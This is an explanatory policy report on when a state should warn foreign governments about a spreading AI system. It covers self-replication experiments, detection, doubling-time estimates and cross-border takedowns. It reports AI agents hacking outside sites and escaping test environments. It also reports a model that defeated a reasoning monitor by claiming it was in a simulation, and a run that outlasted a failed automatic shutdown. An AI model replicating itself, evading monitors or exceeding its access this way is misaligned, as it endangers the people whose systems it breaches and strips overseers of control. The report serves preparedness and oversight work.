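# When a spreading AI system makes disclosure to foreign states worth its costs

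## The choice a state faces when an AI system spreads abroad

An AI system is spreading when copies of it appear on machines its developer does not control, whether the system copies itself or someone copies it. A government can order a company on its territory to switch off a machine, but it has no such power over a machine in another country. Once copies run abroad, the government must either warn the states that have that power or keep quiet and manage alone. Governments have faced similar choices after nuclear accidents, during disease outbreaks and when pursuing botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely.

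Suppose an AI developer tells its government that its security staff have found copies of an unreleased model running on rented servers in three other countries, and that they do not know who put them there. Each copy contains the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model, and nothing the developer does to its own servers will affect a copy elsewhere. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of weights out of the developer's systems, whether by a person or by the model itself. If the copies abroad are now installing further copies without human help, the model is self-replicating.

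The country that took the telephone call is the home state, where the system was developed or escaped, and it must decide about disclosure. Disclosure means telling one or more foreign governments about the event, in confidence or in public. The three countries with the rented servers are host states. Their police and courts can seize or disconnect the machines, so they matter to any takedown, meaning a coordinated effort to remove or disconnect all running copies.

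These labels are harder to apply to an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs to exfiltrate such a model. If a programmer in one country lets a model from another country spread across the internet, both countries fit the description of a home state, and either may know something that the host states do not.

### Where the weights are

Press reports in 2026 used "rogue" and "spread" for quite different kinds of events. For a government deciding whom to tell, the useful questions are where the weights are and who, if anyone, is copying them.

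In the simplest case, the model still runs only on its developer's servers and acts on outside systems from there. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed in 2026 seem to be of this kind. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had spent the previous week hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company said it disabled the model involved, according to Nolan (2026) in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*. Days later, Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic had announced similar break-ins by its own models. China has had at least one case of its own. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent, built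 by scientists linked with the cloud company Alibaba, that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

The agents described in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) spread their activity widely by using other people's websites as hidden message boards. They left messages on these sites, not running copies of the model. The developer could still shut the agents down, and its home state needed no foreign help to make that happen. A foreign victim still has good reason to want a warning, so that it can fix the security hole and look for damage.

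Whoever has the switch may also not know when to use it. OpenAI announced stricter controls on 18 August, but Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI oversight, found evidence of similar activity until at least 16 September.

Theft changes the problem because the developer can no longer shut down the copy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treated a foreign actor's theft of model weights as a separate emergency from an AI system escaping human control. After a theft, a person decides how many copies run, where they run and what they do. That person may well prefer few copies, since a stolen model is worth more to someone who does not share it. Whom the home state should tell depends on who stole the weights. If a criminal group rents the servers, the host state's police are the obvious partner, but if the host state's own intelligence service took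 the weights, a confidential call to that government reveals only that the home state has noticed the theft.

American officials have publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other firms had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models. Distillation falls short of stealing a model because it copies the model's abilities but not its weights, so no copy of the American system runs in China as a result.

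A government faces the most pressure when copies of an AI system install further copies. Researchers have worried about this for some years. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the combined ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new obstacles. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Stickland and colleagues, breaks replication into steps. The system must obtain resources such as money or computing power, get its weights out, install them on new machines and then stay there for a long time. A system that fails at any step cannot keep spreading by itself, though a human accomplice could carry out that step for it.

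Time matters more here than after an ordinary theft. If the number of running copies doubles every three days, ten copies become 320 in fifteen days, which is not long for several ministries to agree on the text of a warning. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic expect doubling times of days for small models on cheap household devices, and add that such a system would have no central point at which anyone could shut it off. A partial takedown may also fail to last, because a system working against its pursuers could leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start again when the countermeasures relax, as Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Cooperation from one of three host states therefore achieves much less than a third of what cooperation from all three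 would.

The size of an escaped model affects how many governments are involved. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the largest models, which may have more than five trillion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), have to run in data centres, where they are easier to watch and stop. A model with a few billion parameters could run on badly secured consumer devices almost anywhere. A small model might therefore spread to a hundred states, compared with a handful for a frontier model.

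As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining spread of an AI system outside a test. AI systems have replicated in experiments, including one with a prototype that Mogensen (2026) described in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, but researchers set those up and gave the systems their targets. The absence of public cases is fair evidence that no large outbreak has happened, but much weaker evidence that no small or recent one has, because developers have been slow to find misbehaviour even on their own servers. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its models' test runs before disclosing its three incidents in July. The search missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records.

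The developer in the hypothetical cannot yet tell whether a thief or the model itself rented the three servers. A thief could also instruct a stolen model to copy itself. The common definition of loss of control, which Gruetzemacher takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, covers systems that are outside anyone's control and that people could recover only at extreme cost or not at all. A stolen model obeying its thief falls outside that definition but may be just as dangerous to the host state. An official who waits to classify the incident before acting could therefore act too late.

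### Who learns of it, and in what order

The developer normally knows first because it holds the logs. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection currently relies on tests before release and the developer's own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. The home government learns next, if the developer tells it. The paper also found that the industry's safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so when the government is told depends heavily on the judgement of a few people at a company with its own reputation to protect.

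Cloud companies can see who pays for a server and how heavily it is used, but they often won't know which model is running on it until someone tells them what to look for. A developer or government that wants their help has to tell them at least part of the secret, and a large cloud company has staff and customers in many countries. Host states are likely to find out last, unless a copy does visible damage on their territory.

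A 2026 case shows how long news of an incident can take to reach national officials. Australia was the victim rather than a host state, since the agent ran on OpenAI's side, but news would reach a host state in much the same way. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the security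 hole on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard nine days after the email arrived.

The first message came 83 days after the breach, and the head of government's staff knew about three months after it. The developer accounts for most of the delay. Australia accounts for the last nine days, which resulted from the choice of channel. A company sent the warning to a public inbox, and no government was involved on the sending side to make sure that the right people read it.

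Outsiders can also upset the order of disclosure. Transluce traced further attacks on Australian government sites that OpenAI had not made public, and its findings suggested that the company might not have known the full extent of the activity. Asymmetric Security, a security start-up, published its own findings only days after it began investigating. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the start-up found OpenAI's agents had taken data from 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the International Energy Agency. A home government may believe it holds a secret that a small firm with access to the right logs is about to publish.

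### Degrees of disclosure

A home state can usually choose whom it tells and how much it discloses. The most limited option is a confidential call from one official to one trusted government. The state could also send technical details to the security agencies of every host state, brief a group of allies, or make a public statement. The government in the hypothetical could ask a host state to disconnect a particular server and say only that the server is running dangerous software, leaving out whose model it is and how it got there. That might be enough to get the server disconnected, but it would be unlikely to persuade the host state to search its whole territory for other affected machines.

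Security agencies already label warnings to show how widely they may be shared. The American advisory on distillation is marked TLP:CLEAR, which lets recipients share it without restriction, while the scheme's stricter labels limit a warning to named people or organisations. Arrangements for AI emergencies are less developed. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the United States work with other countries to ensure that urgent news of such emergencies can be passed on quickly. Because a government can share a confidential warning more widely later but cannot take back a public one, it has reason to start with a few recipients when the facts are poor, provided that the copies are not multiplying in the meantime.

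### What weighs on each side

Governments have four main reasons to stay silent. Another state may respond by attacking or sabotaging the servers or the developer. Gruetzemacher expects that stopping a system entrenched in many countries will take either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty. The home state may also lose its position in an AI race, because rivals learn what its best system can do and may look for the weights. It loses prestige by showing that it could not contain its own technology. Finally, a precise warning may reveal what its intelligence services know, since the government must have had some way to locate a specific server in a foreign city.

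Together these make up the disclosure cost (C), which is what the home state loses once other states know of the event. Most of that loss occurs however they find out, so a state that keeps quiet avoids it only for as long as the event stays secret.

One reason to disclose is that the home state may need foreign help, because copies it cannot reach can still damage its own networks, companies and citizens. The value of help (B) is the harm to the home state that foreign help would prevent if the state disclosed now. B is close to zero while the model runs only on the developer's servers, and it may be very large when copies are multiplying in several countries.

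The other is what the state loses if it is caught. The exposure chance (p) is the probability that the event becomes known abroad even if the home state keeps quiet. If that happens, the state suffers the disclosure cost anyway, plus a concealment penalty (R), the extra loss for having hidden the event. Australia's reaction to OpenAI is a mild example, with a company in the place of a state. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned about the breach. ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that he separately complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

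## Finding out how far and how fast the system has spread

To judge how useful foreign help would be and how likely other states are to find out, an official needs to know, at least roughly, whether the weights have left the developer's systems, which countries the copies are in, what kind of machine they run on and whether they are still multiplying. No single organisation holds all the records needed to answer these questions.

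| What the official needs to know | Records that help | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the weights have left | Logs of access to the weights file and of outgoing data; for an open-weight model, download records | The developer; the platform that hosts the model |
| Which countries the copies are in | Network addresses, customer accounts and the location of each server | Cloud companies; internet providers |
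| What kind of machine they run on | Rental and usage records for AI chips; traffic to and from household devices | Cloud companies; internet providers |
| Whether they are still multiplying | Repeated counts on the same networks; new rentals and large new transfers | All of these, if someone combines their counts |

### Tracing the weights and the copies

A system can hack other computers while its weights remain with the developer. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into outside systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which had happened by October 2026, from full escape, which was still hypothetical then. The official therefore has to ask the developer directly whether the weights have left and what evidence supports the answer.

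How well network logs can show whether a model was copied out depends on the size of its file. A frontier model with five trillion parameters would take up about 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a transfer that large should stand out in the logs of a server that normally sends out text. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model in a 768-megabyte file, which could pass unnoticed in a busy company's traffic. Logs that show no suspicious transfer also prove little if an employee could have carried the file out on a portable drive.

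With an open-weight model, the developer's logs may hold nothing useful. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested AI agents that broke into a machine and set up a model there. Most of the successful agents copied the weights from the machine they were already on, but some downloaded them from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested it. In that case, Hugging Face's download records would be the best trace, but a popular model has so many legitimate downloads that a few more would be hard to pick out.

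To find out which country a copy is running in, investigators usually start with its network address, which leads them to a cloud company or an internet provider. They then need that company's records, because the address may not reveal where the machine is. In one of the tests by Air and colleagues, a single cloud company supplied machines in the United States and Finland.

Cloud companies can look for signs of a new copy. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), newly started model-serving software, and scanning of the network for other machines. But AI companies move large models and start new servers every day, which makes copies harder to spot. The agents also varied their transfer methods and settings from run to run, so a search for one fixed pattern would have missed some of the copies.

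A government may need to send people to the developer rather than wait for a summary. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view of the Hugging Face intrusion. Two of the three investigators came from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. A government could perhaps check a developer's account within a week if it had agreed such access in advance.

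### How fast copies have spread in experiments

The fastest spread so far was between data-centre servers. Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, rented four machines from three cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. On the Canadian machine, they gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model broke into the American machine, copied its own weights and supporting software to it, started the copy and passed the prompt on. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, without human intervention. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have attacked more machines.

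The chain shows that copies can reach four countries in an afternoon, but it was a single demonstration. In repeated laboratory tests, the same model produced a working copy of itself in 33% of attempts, the highest rate for any model copying its own weights. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9% of attempts on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would succeed on all three targets. A copy outside the laboratory could keep trying, so failure rates like these would probably slow the spread but not stop it.

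The same paper reports a higher success rate, 81%, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time. Claude has no access to its own weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so the researchers had it install Qwen's weights instead. The 81% therefore measures how often Claude can break into a machine and set up a model there. It would describe the spread of Claude itself only if somebody had already copied its weights off those servers.

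All these percentages exclude runs where a model refused the task. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those runs lowers its first-target rate from 19% to 7%. Officials should still plan with the higher figures, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

Results of this kind go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that seven leading models could not yet carry out every part of replication. They were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. Five months later, Air and colleagues demonstrated the whole sequence with models that have since been surpassed. An official needs test results for the particular model that has escaped, and the developer is the most likely to have them.

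AI systems have spread more slowly through an ordinary office network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around a small open-weight model. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. They released it on one machine in an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and household-type devices, and let it run for seven days. Over 15 runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. The copies formed about five generations, each installed by the one before.

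The worm took about five days to spread from one machine to about sixteen, half the network. Guan and colleagues explain on their website that it took this long because planning an attack on each machine takes hundreds of queries to the model. Reaching sixteen machines takes four doublings, so the average doubling time was roughly 30 hours. During the last two days the worm added only about four more machines.

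Counting the infected machines in that network would have overestimated the number of copies of the model, because only machines with a suitable GPU ran it. The others ran a lightweight program that sent queries to one of the GPU machines, so they extended the worm's reach without holding any weights. Officials should ask for separate counts of infected machines and machines running the model, especially if a host state reports hundreds of infected cameras and doesn't mention servers.

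Household devices would make the slowest hosts. In one of several experiments at Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, setting up the software for one new copy would take 71 to 150 hours, according to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. If each copy installed one successor at a time and never failed, the number of copies would double every three to six days.

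In another experiment, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tried to spread across eight simulated Android devices. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the experiment, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of the five trials and seven in the fifth. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from the American company Meta, rather than a copy of itself. The experiment therefore showed that a capable model can plant a small one on many devices, but not that a small model can spread by itself. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate.

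This experiment and Palisade's tests of Claude raise the same problem for investigators, who may find a different model on a hijacked machine from the one that broke in. If a Chinese model installed an American one in a third country, the weights on the disk would point to the wrong developer, so officials have to find out what installed the weights as well as identify them.

### Reasons to expect a slower spread outside the laboratory

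The researchers made their targets easy to break into. Each of Palisade's target machines had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the login details were stored where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt gave the agent the name of its target. In the Toronto-led worm study, every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran active defences, and the network had no internal barriers. Zhou and Freeman started their worm on the first device themselves and left an unprotected way into the others. They treat the results as an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

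Others question how new the threat is. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, told Futurism in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has been copying itself between machines for decades, and that only doing it with a locally run language model would be new. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less new than it seems. Network defenders' long experience with worms is reassuring, but a spreading AI system could also use methods that already work for criminals.

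Hardware is probably a bigger obstacle. The larger Qwen model needs about 119 gigabytes of disk space and two data-centre GPUs, and few servers reachable from the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, but they did not test that step at scale. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres either.

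Large file transfers also make the spread easier to detect. Even a compressed model with several billion parameters takes up several gigabytes, and 量子位 points out that an internet provider could notice a TV box that suddenly began sending files of that size. The worm in the Toronto-led study left other traces, including new login keys and the same passwords in use on many machines. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they warn that a hostile designer could use the same abilities to avoid detection.

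These objections make it less likely that a system will start to spread. They matter less once a developer has found copies in three countries, since someone or something has already overcome the obstacles at least three times. After that, they are mainly useful for estimating how fast the system can spread. If all three copies are on rented GPU servers, for instance, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the available servers and the money to rent them allow.

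### How late the developer may notice

A home state can act only after someone notices the problem. Air and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant's figure of 10 days for the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion. In their own tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so a system could copy itself from one machine to the next hundreds of times in those 10 days.

AI developers have sometimes taken much longer than 10 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach, even though the agent was running on OpenAI's servers and the company had the logs. It would have no such logs for a copy running on someone else's machine.

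Anthropic's late discovery of its fourth incident shows how much a search's results depend on which records it covers. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it left the first search to AI agents, which overlooked some of the tests that had internet access. Anthropic found the missing records only while preparing material for METR. A later search scanned 481 million records, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

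The second search is encouraging for a government because it suggests that a developer can check a very large set of records within weeks and rule out further cases with some confidence. It also shows that a developer's report of finding nothing more means little unless the developer can tell the government which records it searched, how it chose them and which ones it left out.

Automatic monitoring might not have detected the incidents. In the most serious of the four, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident because it accepted that claim. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation.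 In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise, but after a fuller analysis it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless. A home state that passes a developer's first account to foreign governments should expect to correct it.

### What a delay costs

While suitable machines are plentiful, the number of copies after a delay is

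N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number of copies now, t is the length of the delay and d is the doubling time. If ten copies are running and the doubling time is three days, a 10-day delay gives 10 × 2^(10/3), or about 101 copies. The delay has multiplied the problem by ten. Starting with 50 copies instead would give about 500, because the multiplying factor depends only on t and d.

| Doubling time | Factor after 2 days | Factor after 5 days | Factor after 10 days |
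|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 3 days | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 7 days | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

An official who can establish only one number in the first days should try to establish the doubling time, because it determines how much harm a delay does. If the doubling time is a week, a government can take several days to check the facts and lose little, but if it is one day, the problem grows 32 times larger during a five-day round of consultations.

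Investigators can make a first estimate of the doubling time from two counts of the system's copies. The doubling time is the time between the counts divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later count to the earlier one. If investigators find 40 copies on Monday and 100 on Friday, the number has grown 2.5 times, which is about 1.3 doublings in four days, so the doubling time is close to three days.

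This estimate depends on comparable counts. If Monday's search covered two cloud companies and Friday's covered five, much of the increase may come from the wider search. Epidemiologists face the same problem when more testing finds more cases. The remedy is to repeat the count at the original two companies on Friday and calculate the doubling time from their figures alone. The other three companies' figures can still be used to estimate the total.

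Investigators can also estimate how many copies they have missed by comparing two separate searches, as biologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose cloud companies find 60 copies by looking at chip usage, internet providers find 50 by looking at traffic, and 20 copies appear on both lists. The internet providers found one in three of the copies on the cloud companies' list. If they also found one in three of all copies, there are about 150 in total, 60 more than the 90 on the two lists combined. The true number is probably higher, since a copy that hides well from one search is likely to hide from the other too.

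A precise count of the copies is less valuable than it seems. If copies double every three days, an official whose count is half the true number is only three days out of date. Waiting three days for a better count lets the number double. That delay is hard to justify unless the better count could change the decision.

The doubling time may also change during the event. In a further test, Zhou and Freeman had a small Qwen model pass notes on its failures to its successors. 量子位 reports that its success rate at setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without any retraining. A system that kept such notes could spread faster over time, so a doubling time estimated in the first week might be too long for the second.

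Palisade also has a public simulator that, according to the technology news site The Decoder, shows what would happen if agents could hack and spread as effectively in the real world as in the tests. The blog Live in the Future reports that the simulator gives 13,000 copies after 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a figure Palisade presents as an upper bound and not a forecast. Starting from one copy, that is a doubling time of about 53 minutes, close to the time each hop took in the chain from Canada to India. But each copy in that chain installed only one successor, so the number of copies grew by one per hop. For the number to double at every hop, all the older copies would also have to keep finding new machines.

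With a three-day doubling time, the number of copies would grow by only 12% in the same 12 hours. An official who hears the figure of 13,000 in a first briefing should ask what kind of machine it is based on.

### When growth levels off

No system can keep doubling for long, because each copy needs a machine that can run it. If doubling continued at the simulator's speed, the copies would outnumber the people on Earth after about 29 hours. Growth slows as suitable machines become harder to find, and stops when none are left.

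A standard way to describe this adds a limit K, the number of copies that the suitable and reachable machines can support:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N0) / N0) × 2^(−t/d))

Suppose there are ten copies, a doubling time of three days and a limit of 1,000. After 10 days this formula gives 92 copies, and the simpler one gives 101. After 20 days it gives about 500 instead of 1,000, and after 30 days about 910 instead of 10,000. The limit therefore makes little difference during the first ten days, when the government is deciding whether to contact anyone.

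K can be very high for a model small enough to run on household devices. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices at its peak, many of them TV boxes and cheap routers. At 15 devices per copy, as in Anthropic's experiment, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies.

Growth can also stop before the system runs out of machines. 量子位 compares this to an epidemic, which dies out if each case leads to less than one new case on average. If each copy installs one successor every three days but defenders usually remove it after two, the spread will not sustain itself. Better passwords on household devices also help, because each copy then takes longer to find its next machine.

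An official should therefore treat a flat count with caution. Defenders may be removing copies as fast as new ones appear, or the system may have used up the machines it can reach. Copies may also have gone dormant and could start spreading again later. New attempts to break into other machines are a useful sign, because they should continue if the system has only run out of targets and drop off if defenders have removed most of the copies.

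The number of copies is a poor guide to the harm they can do. Zhou and Freeman calculate, according to 量子位, that those 133,000 household copies would together have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests runs on two H100s, so twenty copies of it in a data centre would use about as much computing power as all the household copies combined. A host state that reported twenty copies might have as serious a problem as one that reported thousands.

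Access can matter more than computing power. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a single instance of a model worked alone and did not copy its weights. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, 15 outside systems installed the malicious package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

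## Judging whether the state can shut it down without foreign help

Once an official has a rough count of the copies and their doubling time, the next step is to sort the copies by who can switch them off. The home state has the most power over the developer's own servers and the least over private machines in other countries. The delays in this table are rough estimates, measured from when someone has identified the machine.

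| Where the copies run | What the home state can use | Likely delay | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | A request or order to the developer | Seconds to hours | Any copy running elsewhere |
| Domestic cloud companies | The company's terms of service; a court order | Hours to a few days | Copies that nobody has identified |
| Foreign branches of domestic companies | Pressure on the parent company | Hours to days, longer if a local court steps in | Data centres that a local partner operates |
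| Foreign cloud companies | A request | A day if the company agrees, months if it insists on formal legal assistance | Companies that ignore complaints |
| Privately owned machines abroad | Almost nothing without the host state | Weeks to years | Nearly all of them |

### From the developer's servers outward

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before checking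 again. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request.

A stolen copy would run on other software, which never asks Control Room for permission.

A shutdown can fail even on the developer's own servers. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a research model found a gap in its internet filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Palisade's chain of copies took about the same time to get from Canada to India.

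A government can also force a developer to act. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company said it would have to disable both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban, which lasted until 30 June, to cybersecurity concerns. A single US order could end access worldwide because customers used the models on servers that Anthropic controlled.

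A domestic cloud company can usually disconnect a rented server under its own terms of service. If it hesitates, the government needs a court order or an emergency power. Removing an AI system from privately owned computers in the country takes longer, because they have many owners, most of whom do not know that anything is wrong. In August 2024, the US Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants to delete PlugX, malware that it linked to Chinese state hackers. By early January 2025, it had cleaned about 4,258 computers, all in the United States.

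Large cloud companies run data centres in many countries, and an engineer in Seattle can often switch off a server in Frankfurt. Pressing the parent company is therefore the quickest way to reach a copy abroad, but the state's legal power to force a shutdown is weaker than the company's technical ability to carry it out. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, but doesn't authorise the government to order machines shut down. Customers can also challenge a shutdown in a local court. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to an Indian oil refiner, Nayara Energy, because of European Union sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services within days. In China, local partners operate the data centres that carry Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, so an order to the American parent may achieve nothing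 there.

The home state has no authority over a foreign cloud company, but it can send a complaint, as any victim of hacking can. A reputable company may disconnect the server the same day. Other companies attract criminal customers by ignoring complaints, and a thief renting servers has good reason to choose one of those.

To delete a copy on a private machine abroad without foreign help, the home state would have to break into the machine. That would probably be a crime under the host state's law, and the host state might treat it as an attack.

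### How quickly the copies grow back

Suppose a takedown removes 95% of the copies. The remaining 5% must grow twentyfold to restore the original number, which takes 4.3 doublings. If the copies double every three days, that takes about 13 days.

In general, if a share r of the copies survives and the doubling time d stays the same, the time until the old number returns is

T = d × log2(1/r)

| Share removed | Days until the old number returns, if copies double every day | Every 3 days | Every 7 days |
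|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10 | 23 |
| 95% | 4.3 | 13 | 30 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 20 | 47 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 30 | 70 |

With a three-day doubling time, cutting the number of surviving copies to a tenth adds only ten days to the time the system needs to grow back. The formula may overestimate that time for a system whose growth had levelled off for lack of machines. A takedown that leaves those machines running and unprotected frees them for new copies, so the survivors can multiply at full speed again.

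The shares refer to all copies, including those nobody has found. In the earlier example of two overlapping searches, investigators knew of 90 out of about 150 copies. Removing all 90 would take down 60% of the total, which would be back at 150 in four days.

The same calculation applies to a home state acting alone. Suppose that of 100 copies, 35 run at domestic cloud companies, 20 at those companies' foreign branches, 30 at foreign cloud companies and 15 on private machines abroad. The home state can remove at most 55 by itself, and if the copies double every three days, the remaining 45 grow back to 100 in three and a half days. If every foreign cloud company also helps, the takedown removes 85% of the copies, but the 15 left on private machines grow back to 100 in eight days.

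A state can remove a smaller share of the copies each time if it can repeat the operation soon. For the number of copies to fall over time, each round must remove more than 1 − 2^(−T/d) of them, where T is now the time between rounds and d is the doubling time. With a three-day doubling time, each round must remove more than 50% if rounds are three days apart, 80% if they are weekly, 96% if they are fortnightly and 99.9% if they are 30 days apart. Weekly rounds are realistic for cloud companies that have agreed to keep searching, but much less realistic if every round needs new court orders in several countries.

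Timing matters as much as coverage. Suppose 200 copies are split evenly between two countries. The copies double every three days, and half of the new ones settle in each country. The first country removes all of its copies on Monday, and the second does the same on Thursday. By Thursday, the 100 copies left after Monday have become 200, and 50 of the new ones are in the first country. Those 50 survive, a quarter of the original number, even though each country removed every copy it had at the time. If the gap were one day, 13 copies would survive. To leave no more than 1% of the original number, the two countries would have to act within about four hours of each other.

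The home state could remove the copies more slowly if it closed the security holes as it went, so that new copies could not get back in. Where that is impossible and copies double every three days, it should aim to reach at least 99% of them within a few hours and have a second round ready for the following week. Few governments could do that across borders without asking other states for help.

### What botnet takedowns achieved

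Police and security companies have done something similar for years, and their record gives some idea of how long cooperation takes and how often the results last.

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, spread to millions of machines. The infected machines looked for instructions at internet addresses that changed every day. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, formed a group that registered or blocked these addresses before the worm's creators could use them. When a new version began generating 50,000 possible addresses a day across more than 100 top-level domains, such as .cn and .uk, the group needed the cooperation of the registries that run those domains. It secured this within weeks, and China's registry was among the early members. The creators lost control of the network,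 but most machines stayed infected. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology estimated that nearly a million still were.

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, infected between 500,000 and a million computers. The infected computers passed instructions to one another, so there was no single server to seize. *Wired* later reported that researchers gained control of 99% of the network in an early attempt to take it over. They had missed a small group of machines still in contact with the operators' servers, and in the second week the operators used those machines to take back the rest.

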